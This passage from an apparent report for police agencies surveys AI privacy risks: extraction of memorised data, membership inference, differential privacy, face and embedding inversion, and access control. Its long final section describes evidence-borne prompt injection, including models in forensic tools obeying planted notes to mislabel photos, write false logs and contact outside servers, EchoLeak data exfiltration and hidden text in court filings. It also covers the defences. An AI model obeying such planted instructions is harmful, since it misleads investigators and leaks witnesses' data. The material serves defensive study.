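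*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests whether phone numbers can be recovered from two small open models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The training data included 2,000 emails with a target phone number. Each model was given the text before the number and checked on whether it continued with the right digits. Meta's Llama model did so for 33.5 percent of the numbers it had been trained on once and 73.6 percent of those it had been trained on five times. Alibaba's Qwen model reached 44.8 and 94.4 percent. Enron's emails have been public for two decades, so both models may have been trained on some of the numbers before fine-tuning, which could make these rates too high.

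An attacker also needs to know which numbers are correct, and the probabilities the models assigned to their answers help identify them. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model had assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 91 percent of the time.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data and varied the number of copies from one to 50. The same Llama model revealed very little after one copy, 16.4 percent of the secrets after five and 64.4 percent after ten. The other laboratory, using different text, had found that this model leaked 73.6 percent after five copies. One of Google's Gemma models leaked 46.9 percent after five copies, while another stayed near zero until 20. An agency therefore can't look up a safe number of repetitions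 and would have to test its own model. Repetition is common in case files, where a witness's phone number may appear in the statement, the contact sheet, the call records and every later report that quotes them.

Results on real confidential records look milder. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input records but not in the plans the models were trained to write. When the researchers supplied the text before a name, the smallest Llama model completed the name correctly once, the same as before fine-tuning. When they also supplied the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but the number of different names stayed at 15.

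Szep and colleagues also found that repetition explained less than 24 percent of the variation in which names leaked. This conflicts with Noor's results, but in Noor's experiment the secrets were the answers the model was trained to give. A police model trained to draft reports would be closer to Noor's case, because the reports it learns to write contain names.

The fine-tuned models in these experiments were mostly small, and larger ones tend to memorise more. On a benchmark of passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports about 20 percent recovery from a model with 125 million parameters and about 71 percent from one with 6 billion.

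A model that reveals no case data when an agency tests it may still reveal some after its next update. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned people's email addresses and then partly lost them during training on other text. They had each model generate candidate addresses, kept those to which it assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on them. Recovery of the real addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models, although the researchers had supplied no real addresses. The same fine-tuned add-on raised recovery from 42 to 63 percent in a model that had previously been trained on the addresses, but had no effect on a matched model that had not.

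The attack in that experiment requires fine-tuning the model, so it suits someone who has stolen a copy or a customer of a service that offers fine-tuning. It worked much less well when the link between name and secret was random, as it is for a phone number, and also after training meant to make the model forget. The general effect also occurs in larger models. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

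The obvious defences are to remove duplicates and filter out personal details before training. Noor's results suggest that removing duplicates helps a great deal, but a tool that deletes identical documents will miss a phone number that appears in 20 different documents. Software can find phone numbers by their format. Names are harder to find, and Szep and colleagues needed pattern rules, a language model and manual checks to mark them in the hospital records. Staff have to spend time on this for each new batch of files.

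As with anonymous tips, the facts of a case may identify people even without their names. The evidence on court documents is fairly reassuring but old. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), language models mostly failed to identify people in anonymised Swiss rulings. They succeeded only when given hand-picked news articles, and only in cases the researchers had already solved by hand. Today's models are much stronger and can search for the articles themselves.

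After training, an operator can try to make a model forget particular names, or train it to favor answers that withhold them. Szep and colleagues found that these methods generally balanced privacy and accuracy more consistently than measures taken during training. But the only way to be sure that a model doesn't contain a witness's statement is to train it without the statement. For most agencies, it is probably best not to train on case text at all.

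### Working out who was in the training data

A record's presence in the training data can itself be secret. If an agency trained a model only on informants' reports, anyone who could show that a certain report was in the set would know that it came from an informant. If the set held only suspects' photographs, a man who could show that his was among them would learn that the police suspected him. This risk applies only to training data, and suppliers usually train face recognisers on their own pictures rather than on the police gallery.

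The standard method is the likelihood-ratio attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced. Let f be the trained model and x the record in question. Write Q_in for the models that training might produce with x in the data, and Q_out for those it might produce without x. The attacker calculates

Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

and decides that x was in the data if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, states that no other test catches more true members at the same rate of false alarms.

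Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a whole model, so the attacker estimates them from the model's loss on x, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the record. He trains many "shadow" models, some with x and some without, and records each one's loss on x. He then fits a bell curve to each group's losses and checks which curve better fits the real model's loss. The test becomes weaker if losses don't follow a bell curve, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025).

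Suppose shadow models trained on a statement have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those trained without it average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real model's loss is 2.1, Λ is e^1.6, or about 5, so that loss is about five times as likely if the statement was in the training data as if it wasn't. But if only one in 100 such statements was in the data, the probability that this one was included rises only to about 5 percent.

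The attacker needs the record itself, or something close to it, to run the test. A suspect has his own messages and photographs, but a gang will rarely have the text of an informant's report. The method is therefore more useful to suspects checking for their own data than to people hunting informants.

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on language models. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random text from the training set higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Under typical conditions, in which a model sees each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When they instead trained one small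 model with two passes over half of the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found much more leakage after fine-tuning. Their test needs no shadow models. It compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, only at the tokens the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Fine-tuning on a text usually raises the probability of the correct token, even where the model still ranks another token higher. On Wikipedia text, the test detected 66.3 percent of the texts used for fine-tuning while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other texts.

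The two results are compatible, because during training a large model processes billions of tokens once, while a fine-tuned model may process a small set of documents several times. A police force that fine-tuned a model on its own files should therefore expect the higher risk.

Even the stronger test produces many false alarms when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 candidate reports were really in the training data, it would flag about 66 of them and also 99 of the others, so three flags in five would be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with image and purchase data. It also found that, at the strictest thresholds, the attack flagged quite different records when the training was repeated, and it concludes that earlier work overstated the threat. That is reassuring for most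 data, but a gang looking for an informant might act on weak evidence, and the false alarms could then get innocent people hurt.

Standard measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early, weakened the attack in tests by Jebreel and colleagues without making the models less accurate. An operator can also hide the token probabilities that Ilić's test needs. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, reduced Ilić's detection rate on one model from 82.6 to 1.5 percent. But the models that leaked Enron phone numbers had also been fine-tuned with LoRA, so a low detection rate on a membership test does not prove that nobody can extract text. Noor and colleagues found that their membership test was barely better than chance at predicting which secrets could be extracted, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the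 risks of membership detection and extraction.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let D and D' be two sets of training data that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D' and S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D') in S] + δ.

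ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break the limit set by ε. Noor and colleagues set δ to one in 100,000.

With δ = 0, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Seeing the model can therefore multiply an attacker's odds that the record was in the data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, so his confidence afterwards is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73 percent when ε = 1, but 99.97 percent when ε = 8, which is almost no limit. Jebreel and colleagues call a privacy budget meaningful only if ε is 1 or less.

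A differential privacy guarantee usually covers one training record, but a witness may appear in many. With δ = 0, the limit for someone in k records is kε. If each document is one record, a model trained with ε = 1 therefore gives a witness who appears in eight documents only the protection of ε = 8. Police buyers need to protect people, so they should ask whether a supplier's ε applies to a person or only to a document.

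In practice, developers achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can influence each update to the model and adding random noise. Noor and colleagues did this with a privacy budget of ε = 5, which in theory allows an attacker to reach 99.3 percent confidence. They recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those planted 50 times. Budgets of 3 and 8 worked just as well against these attacks. The theoretical figure is a worst case that these attacks came nowhere near, but a better attacker might get close to it.

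Differentially private training made the models much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 78.8 to 47.4 percent, where guessing would get about a third. A Gemma model fell from 86.5 to 73.8 percent. Capping each example's influence on training without adding noise preserved accuracy, but the Llama model then leaked every secret that had 50 copies. Szep and colleagues also found that results varied a lot between differentially private training runs. A model that can't reliably judge whether one statement contradicts another is a poor assistant for detectives, so this loss of accuracy gives agencies another reason to keep case text out of training.

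### Rebuilding a face from a template

A decoder turns a face recogniser's template back into a picture. Training one requires many faces paired with their templates. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker who collects public photographs or generates artificial faces, then submits them to the recogniser to get their templates. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the recogniser or have the photographs it was trained on. After training the decoder on these pairs, the attacker gives it the stolen template.

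A rebuilt face can be useful without being a perfect likeness. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a recogniser other than the one under attack finds the rebuilt and real faces similar enough. It measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two faces' embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The thresholds were only about 0.11, chosen to balance wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. A face that passes this test might not be recognisable to a neighbour.

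The success rate for rebuilt faces depends heavily on which photograph they are compared with. In 2018, Guangcan Mai and colleagues rebuilt faces from templates and tested them on a recogniser set to accept about one stranger in 1,000. It accepted 95 percent of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the photograph used to make the template, but only 58 percent when it compared them with another photograph of the same person. The second figure is a better guide to whether a thief could use a stolen template to find the person. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so current rates may well be higher.

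Police galleries usually hold the photographs themselves, so a thief who gets into one does not need to reconstruct faces from templates. Such reconstruction, called inversion, matters where templates are copied without the photographs, for example to a backup, a handheld device or a supplier's log. According to *DiffMI* (2025), operators often leave templates unencrypted because they consider them harmless.

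A stolen face template could identify a witness even if no decoder existed to reconstruct the face. A thief who can use the recogniser that produced the template can run people's public profile pictures through it and look for the closest match.

Under the international standard ISO/IEC 24745, nobody should be able to reconstruct a face from a protected template or link the template to the same person's template in another database, and the operator should be able to cancel it and issue a replacement. A common method is to transform each template with a secret key that differs between databases. After a leak, the operator changes the key and makes new templates, so the stolen ones no longer match anything in the system.

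The transformation can discard detail and make the search less accurate, which in police work may put more innocent people on the candidate list. The protection may also fail if a thief steals the key along with the templates, so the operator has to store them separately.

Homomorphic encryption avoids some of this by letting a server calculate the distance between two templates without decrypting either. Only the holder of the key can read the result. The calculation is much slower than ordinary comparison, and the encrypted templates take up more space. This is tolerable for checking one traveller against one passport, but a face search compares each probe with the whole gallery, and live camera systems do so for every passer-by. Encryption also doesn't stop someone who logs in as an examiner from running a search.

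### Rebuilding text from an index

An agency that never trains a model on case files probably still has a search index containing embeddings. For a passage x, the index holds e = φ(x), where φ is the embedding model. Inversion means using e alone to find a text close to x in meaning, or even in wording.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used two trained models to reconstruct text from a stolen embedding. The inverter makes a first guess at the text. The corrector receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and rewrites the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. The software embeds the new version and repeats the correction up to five times, stopping early if the embedding gets no closer. Both models were trained on about 8.8 million short web passages. For an embedding model sold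 by OpenAI, the training took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which a criminal group could easily afford.

The attack recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, and 24.5 percent of general ones. For an embedding model from the French company Mistral, the rates were 31.6 and 18.5 percent. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health prompts may have been easy to recover because many share the same phrasing. Police reports are also full of stock phrases, but the sensitive details are the names and addresses within them, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered these correctly.

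Earlier work cited in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. The 2026 paper extends the attack to indexes made from images of pages. Exact recovery should be harder for passages in a case-file index, because they are often several times longer and an embedding has a fixed size regardless of text length.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing text from the embeddings of any model, without training a new inverter for each. The reconstructions are less precise but close in meaning to the original, which may be enough for a thief to learn who witnessed a shooting and tell the suspect.

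One defence is to add random noise to each embedding. This makes inversion harder but search worse, because the noise alters the distances that the search relies on. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this because multiplying changes an embedding's length but not its direction, so an attacker can divide each embedding by its length and get back what he would have had without the secret number.

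Some systems can search embeddings without decrypting them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers several and finds that such protections commonly make retrieval slower or less accurate. A less demanding option is to protect the index like the text itself. The agency would encrypt the index in storage, keep the keys elsewhere, apply the same access limits as for the case file, and delete a statement's embeddings whenever it deletes the statement.

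### Answers from someone else's case

The remaining route needs no stolen data or technical skill. For example, a detective might ask a case-file assistant who drives a silver van and get an answer that includes a passage from an informant's file in a case she has no right to see. The search selects passages whose embeddings are close to that of the question, regardless of who is asking. If the assistant uses one account with access to every file, locking the informant's file in the case-management system won't prevent this, because the index has its own copy of the passage.

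The defence is to check the user's permissions before any text reaches the model. A filter on the finished answer can miss forbidden text that the model has paraphrased. The database can do the check during retrieval by returning only the rows the user is allowed to read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports a test in which this check reduced leakage between customers sharing a system from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries.

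Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a system that leaked on 0.2 percent of queries would have about a one-in-seven chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries. A better reason to trust a database check is that it applies a fixed rule, whereas a filter that infers from the wording what a user should see can be wrong.

A tester can also look for leaks directly. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three invented departments with 100 documents each, sends 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents, and counts how many return at least one forbidden passage. A police force could do the same with invented cases, at little cost and without putting real witnesses at risk.

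*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that when several people take part in a conversation with an assistant, the assistant should use only material that all of them may read. Likewise, the group should use a fine-tuned model only if every member has access to every document the model was trained on. In a police force, where access differs from case to case, this could require a separate model for each investigation team.

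Software that follows links between records needs to check the user's permission at every step. If an assistant goes from a phone number to its owner and then to the owner's other cases, permission to see the first record does not imply permission to see the last. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that makes these repeated checks. Even with such checks, *Permit* (2026) warns that a model can sometimes infer forbidden facts by combining passages the user is allowed to see. An informant's identity could leak this way if one report gives the time of a meeting and another shows who was there.

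Permission checks depend on someone labelling every file correctly and updating the index when a judge seals a statement or a detective leaves the case. If the index refreshes its labels only once a night, a newly sealed statement stays accessible until the next refresh.

The bigger drawback for police is that strict checks hide links between cases, and finding those links is one of the main reasons to buy a shared system. One compromise, which European forces already use when they compare DNA profiles across borders, is to report only that a match exists and require a separate request for the details. This protects the contents of the informant's file, but the detective still learns that another team is interested in the silver van.

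## Instructions hidden in evidence and court documents

Permission checks control which passages reach a language model but do not screen their content. A message on a suspect's phone passes every check because the detective on the case is entitled to read it. If the message contains an instruction, the model may follow it. This is evidence-borne prompt injection, and a suspect can prepare it long before an arrest.

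### Why a model may obey the evidence

When a detective asks for a summary of the contents of a phone seized in a shooting case, software first extracts the text of the messages and documents. This usually discards colour, font size and layout, so white text on a white page comes out like any other text. The platform then combines the vendor's standing instructions, the detective's question and the extracted passages into a prompt, and the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens.

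Developers train models to carry out requests and to give the operator's part of the prompt priority over the rest. But a model learns that priority from examples, and nothing in the software enforces it. If a sentence in a seized note reads like an order from the forensic laboratory, the model may treat it as one. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have no equivalent. Safeguards therefore only make it less likely that a model will obey instructions in the data.

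A forensic examiner has to go through what is on a suspect's phone, including strange emails that an office worker could delete unread. Hashing doesn't reveal instructions planted in the data, because they were there before the laboratory made its copy. They may also have come from someone who wanted to frame the suspect.

### What planted text could do to the shooting case

In one of the 40,000 messages, the suspect arranges to buy a gun. He could word a note elsewhere on the phone so that the model treats that conversation as irrelevant. The summary would then leave it out, and the detective would have no reason to look for it.

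Planted text could also put a false conclusion into the summary, such as that the suspect was in another city that night, or that the neighbour who saw the shooting had threatened to invent a story about him. Detectives who believed the claim about the neighbour could stop trusting their best witness.

If the model is an agent with web access, as in some police tools, planted text could make it send data to outsiders. The suspect's note could make it request a web address that contains the neighbour's name, and the website's operator would find the name in the site's log. Even if the request contained no case data, the suspect's associates would learn from it that the police had opened the phone.

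Nobody appears to have publicly reported any of these outcomes in a real criminal investigation, but attackers have tried the method on other investigators. In 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing text that told an AI analyst to report that it had found no malware (cited in Nakajima, 2026, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*). Network logs are vulnerable too, because intruders can write some of the text in them. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such text affects a model's summaries and its sorting of alerts.

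### False claims, instructions and who can see them

Criminals interfered with digital evidence long before language models existed. Breitinger and colleagues extend older classifications of such interference to cover language models. They describe an attack by its objective, its technique, where it sits in the evidence and how the attacker conceals it.

Techniques for interfering with forensic analysis can be divided into five types. Destruction removes evidence before anyone examines it. Hiding prevents a reader from finding it, and obstruction prevents a reader from processing all of it, for example by adding more text than an AI model can take in. Modification plants a false claim, such as an invented chat or a wrong location in a photograph's metadata. Injection plants an instruction for the model, or a software exploit that takes over a forensic tool.

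Most defences look for instructions, but the same words can work as a false claim or as an instruction, and nobody can tell from the text alone which way a model will take them. If a note states that the laboratory has already cleared a certain file, a model might take this as an order to skip the file, whereas an examiner would see a claim to check.

The attack also depends on who can see the text. Breitinger and colleagues use the term "perception gap" for differences in what the tools, the examiner and the model detect in the same evidence. The table gives some of their examples for a setup in which the tools extract text and metadata, the examiner looks at documents in an ordinary viewer, and the model reads only text. "Hidden" means that one of the three processes the material but can't detect the manipulation from it alone, and "out of reach" means that one of the three can't examine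 the material at all.

| Where the text sits | Extraction tools | Examiner | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text on a white PDF page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Metadata of a photograph | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the platform passes it on |
| Words inside a picture | Out of reach | Visible | Out of reach |

White text and metadata are the best places for an attacker to hide instructions, because the model reads them and the examiner usually doesn't. The best choice depends on the setup, since an examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the formatted page would see the white text, and a model that can process images might read instructions in a picture.

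A suspect could prepare such an attack without inside knowledge of the police. Commercial forensic products have the same built-in prompts for every customer, so a suspect who guesses which product the police use could practise on a copy. The attack might fail if the vendor has since changed the prompts or the laboratory uses a different product.

### Three demonstrations on invented evidence

Breitinger and colleagues tested whether planted text works in practice by building disk images of synthetic evidence and loading them into Autopsy, a widely used forensic program. A connector gave a language model 18 read-only tools for examining the case. The model in the reported runs was Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model running on the examiner's own computer. Each planted note was plain, visible text, and each demonstration was a single live run.

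The first demonstration used two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note written to look like the output of an image classifier. According to the note, the animals were triceratopses and the reader should disregard the rhinoceros label. When the examiner asked whether there were any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered that the case currently contained none and cited the note as its reason.

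An attentive examiner could have caught this, because the answer named the note and the photographs could be opened. The model could not view the photographs because the connector returned every file as text. When the researchers added an image-viewing tool, Gemma 4 12B flagged the contradiction between the note and the photographs. The tool did not stop the attack on the other model they tested.

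In another run, a note claimed that the storage device was faulty and that laboratory procedure required a log entry before any findings. The Autopsy connector has no tool for writing files, but the examiner had attached one. The note didn't name a folder, so the model searched for one it could write to and left a file there stating that the extracted data was unreliable. If that file entered the case record unnoticed, a defence lawyer could cite it against the evidence as the laboratory's own warning.

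In the remaining demonstration, the note led the model to contact the researchers' external server. The note presented a web address as part of a quality-assurance programme and instructed the model to contact it before reporting any result. The model could do so because the examiner had attached a tool for fetching web pages. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack, but it complied anyway, so a defence that relies on the model recognising an attack would have failed here.

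Only the rhinoceros note changed the answer to the examiner's question. The other two affected the workstation, and that could damage a case without changing any findings.

All three attacks also worked on a larger Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. The false label worked on a small model from Mistral, and the file and network attacks worked on models from Alibaba and OpenAI. But the attacks failed in many runs, often because the model never opened the note, and they succeeded less often on larger models. They seem to require a model that can find the note among thousands of files but cannot recognize it as suspicious.

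These results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The tests used small, freely downloadable models rather than the commercial products that police buy. Stronger models might resist the attacks better, but they are also better at finding files and using tools, so fewer attacks would probably fail simply because the model never read the note.

### How often an injection works

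Kim, Kim and Min (2026) named evidence-borne prompt injection and measured its effect on triage, the first sorting of evidence by whether it needs attention. The programme of DFRWS (2026), a digital forensics conference, lists their paper for 22 October. The conference accepted 15 of 76 submissions after peer review.

The researchers wrote 300 synthetic message items and made 9,000 variants of them with added instructions. A tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each one as suspicious or normal and gave it a risk level and an issue type. Its suspicion labels were almost always right on the clean items, but on the altered ones it gave the label the attacker wanted in 31.3 percent of cases.

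Instructions to label a normal item suspicious worked in 54.1 percent of cases, while instructions to label a suspicious item normal worked in 8.5 percent. This may be because instructions to an AI make a message look suspicious, which helps the first kind of attack and hinders the second.

The attack that gets incriminating messages labelled normal succeeds less often, but it may be more harmful for police because those messages may never reach anyone. At a success rate of 8.5 percent, a suspect who had planted instructions in 100 incriminating messages would hide about eight of them. If a harmless message is labelled suspicious, a detective can read it and see the mistake, although hundreds of these errors would waste days and might cast suspicion on the people who wrote the messages.

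A simple defence, telling the model in the prompt to treat the evidence as untrusted data, cut the overall success rate of the attacks from 31.3 to 0.6 percent, with no loss of accuracy on clean items. About 54 of the 9,000 variants still succeeded. The test covered only one model, released by OpenAI in 2024, and used short invented messages and instructions written in advance. It doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who saw its wording and wrote around it.

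Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested an agent that investigates hacked computers using Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from machines across a network. Text planted in a scheduled task contained an instruction to report no threat. The text before the instruction imitated the end of Velociraptor's data, so the instruction looked like a separate message. Nakajima ran this attack 50 times for each combination of four models and four ways of asking for the investigation, each more casual than the last.

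| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps, fixed output form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

The Qwen model went from never following the planted text to following it in every run when the prompt changed but the evidence stayed the same. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's success rate in someone else's test applies to its own prompts. It also can't expect detectives to word every question as carefully as an engineer would, so the vendor would have to build that wording into the product.

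Nakajima credits the low rates in the first row to the fixed output form, which left no room for the sentence the attacker had dictated. That may be part of the reason, but the same request also listed specific warning signs to look for, and the experiment didn't test the two separately. An attacker who knew the form could write an instruction that fits it, such as one that sets the field for suspicious activity to "false". Zero successes in 50 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

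### Hidden text in court filings

The best-documented real attempt to influence a court's AI comes from a civil case. In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, filed a motion that contained, in tiny white type, instructions for any AI model reading the document to agree with it. The court described the text as invisible to people but "fully legible to any software" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

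Someone at the court noticed that the filing had more white space than Elliott's others, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott called the text an audit of the court's systems and hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob clip. On 6 August Spader revoked his right to file electronically, so he must now file on paper as the case continues.

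The hidden instructions had no effect on the ruling. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the state's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings, and that the judge had denied the motion after reading it on paper. He held that the attempt was still wrong, and compared it to a private message to a judge that the other side can't see or answer.

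Instructions hidden in a filing could reach a model even if the court has no official AI system for reviewing documents. The other side's lawyers might have used a model to summarise the filing. According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, Spader himself acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision, though he checked the work independently. If a judge or clerk gives such a tool the text of a filing, any hidden instructions could be included.

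In a Brazilian case, by contrast, the court used AI. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes how two lawyers in a labour case in Parauapebas hid text telling the court's AI to treat their filing leniently. The system, Galileu, flagged the text before the model processed it. In May 2026 the court fined the lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about 16,000 dollars, and referred them to the bar.

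A criminal court has more reason to worry than either of these. Prosecutors and defence lawyers exchange thousands of pages, and much of that material comes from witnesses, suspects and companies. A lawyer could file a document without knowing that it contained hidden text, and fining the lawyer would then punish the wrong person.

Spader also noticed a weakness in Connecticut's rules. Since June 2026 the state has required people to verify AI output before they file it. That rule addresses invented court cases and similar errors, but it doesn't cover someone who manipulates the input of another person's AI.

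### Data that leaves without a click

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer questions, shows how planted text can leak an office's data. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published the flaw in June under the name EchoLeak.

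In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, the attacker only had to send one email. It stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question and the retrieval system selected the email as relevant. Copilot then read the attacker's instructions together with the company's own documents, and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The address belonged to an image, which the application loaded automatically, and the request for the image sent the data to the attacker without the user having to click on a link.

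According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attack got past several protections, including a Microsoft classifier trained to recognise prompt injection and a filter that removed suspicious links. The attacker did not need a stolen password. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw to take customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

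Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that three conditions made the attack possible: the assistant had access to private data, it read text from strangers, and it could send data out. A case-file assistant always meets the first two conditions, because investigators want it to read private data and strangers' text, so the agency can only remove its ability to send data out.

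Hidden text can also trick users into giving away their logins. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor hid text, disguised as a witness quotation, in a document for Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers made by vLex. Lee and Wood report that when a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a false login page appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex has fixed the flaw, but the case matters to police because a stolen login gives access to far more than the model was processing.

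### Marking and detecting planted text

In the simplest defence, the operator tells the model that everything between certain markers is evidence to analyse and contains no valid instructions. Kim and colleagues tested a method of this kind. In tests by Hines and colleagues (2024), a version called spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. Breitinger and colleagues consider the defence stronger when the software automatically wraps every tool result in markers than when the operator only puts a warning in the prompt. But an attacker who knows the markers can imitate them, so the software should choose new ones for each request.

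A detector examines the text before the main model reads it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on known attacks. DataSentinel, proposed in 2025, instead gives a model a test instruction together with the document and flags the document if the model fails to follow the test instruction. This can catch an instruction in unfamiliar wording, but not a false claim such as a forged message about being in another city, because the message doesn't order the model to do anything.

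False claims don't always mislead a model, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton that added comments to code stating that someone had already audited it. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of the eight models that reviewed the code. A model can check such a comment against the code beside it, but it has much less to check against when a suspect writes in a message that he spent the evening at his sister's.

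Detectors also miss instructions that don't look like text. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan disguised instructions as lists of numbers, and the attack succeeded in 94.3 percent of trials against the strongest text-based detector in their main test.

An attacker can often rewrite planted text until it defeats a defence that passed a fixed test. Milad Nasr of Anthropic addressed this problem in a June 2026 talk listed by Stanford (2026).

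A suspect is usually at a disadvantage compared with someone attacking a public chatbot, because he can't watch the police system respond and try again. But he can rehearse on the same product or a similar model, and he can plant many versions of a hidden instruction on one phone. Marking and detection are still worth having because they take little effort and stop careless attempts, but an agency shouldn't give an agent more freedom because it uses them.

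### Limiting what the model can do

A more reliable approach is to separate the model that reads evidence from the one that can act. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known version, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns pieces of information, such as a date or a phone number. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks any step that the operator's rules forbid.

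Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as handling email while attackers plant instructions in the data. AgentDojo determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the agent's actions, because a language model used as a judge could be manipulated by the same planted text. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence.

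Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable if it keeps witnesses' names from leaking. But the guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, not the accuracy of a summary. The model that reads a suspect's messages can still leave out one about a gun without taking any forbidden step. Separation therefore protects personal data, such as a neighbour's address, better than it protects the investigation's findings.

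Restricting an agent's tools has the same limit. Nakajima showed that planted text could make an agent run commands on the machine under investigation, move to other machines and send data outside. Giving the agent an investigator's permissions instead of an administrator's prevented these actions. The agent could still hide a threat or blame a harmless program, because writing a false report requires no special permission.

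To control outbound data, the agency can block the agent's network connection or allow only a short list of internal addresses. It should also prevent the answer screen from loading images or making links clickable, since EchoLeak and the false vLex login page both exploited how an application displayed an answer. If detectives need web searches, the agency could run them through a separate agent that has no access to case files and receives only queries a person has approved.

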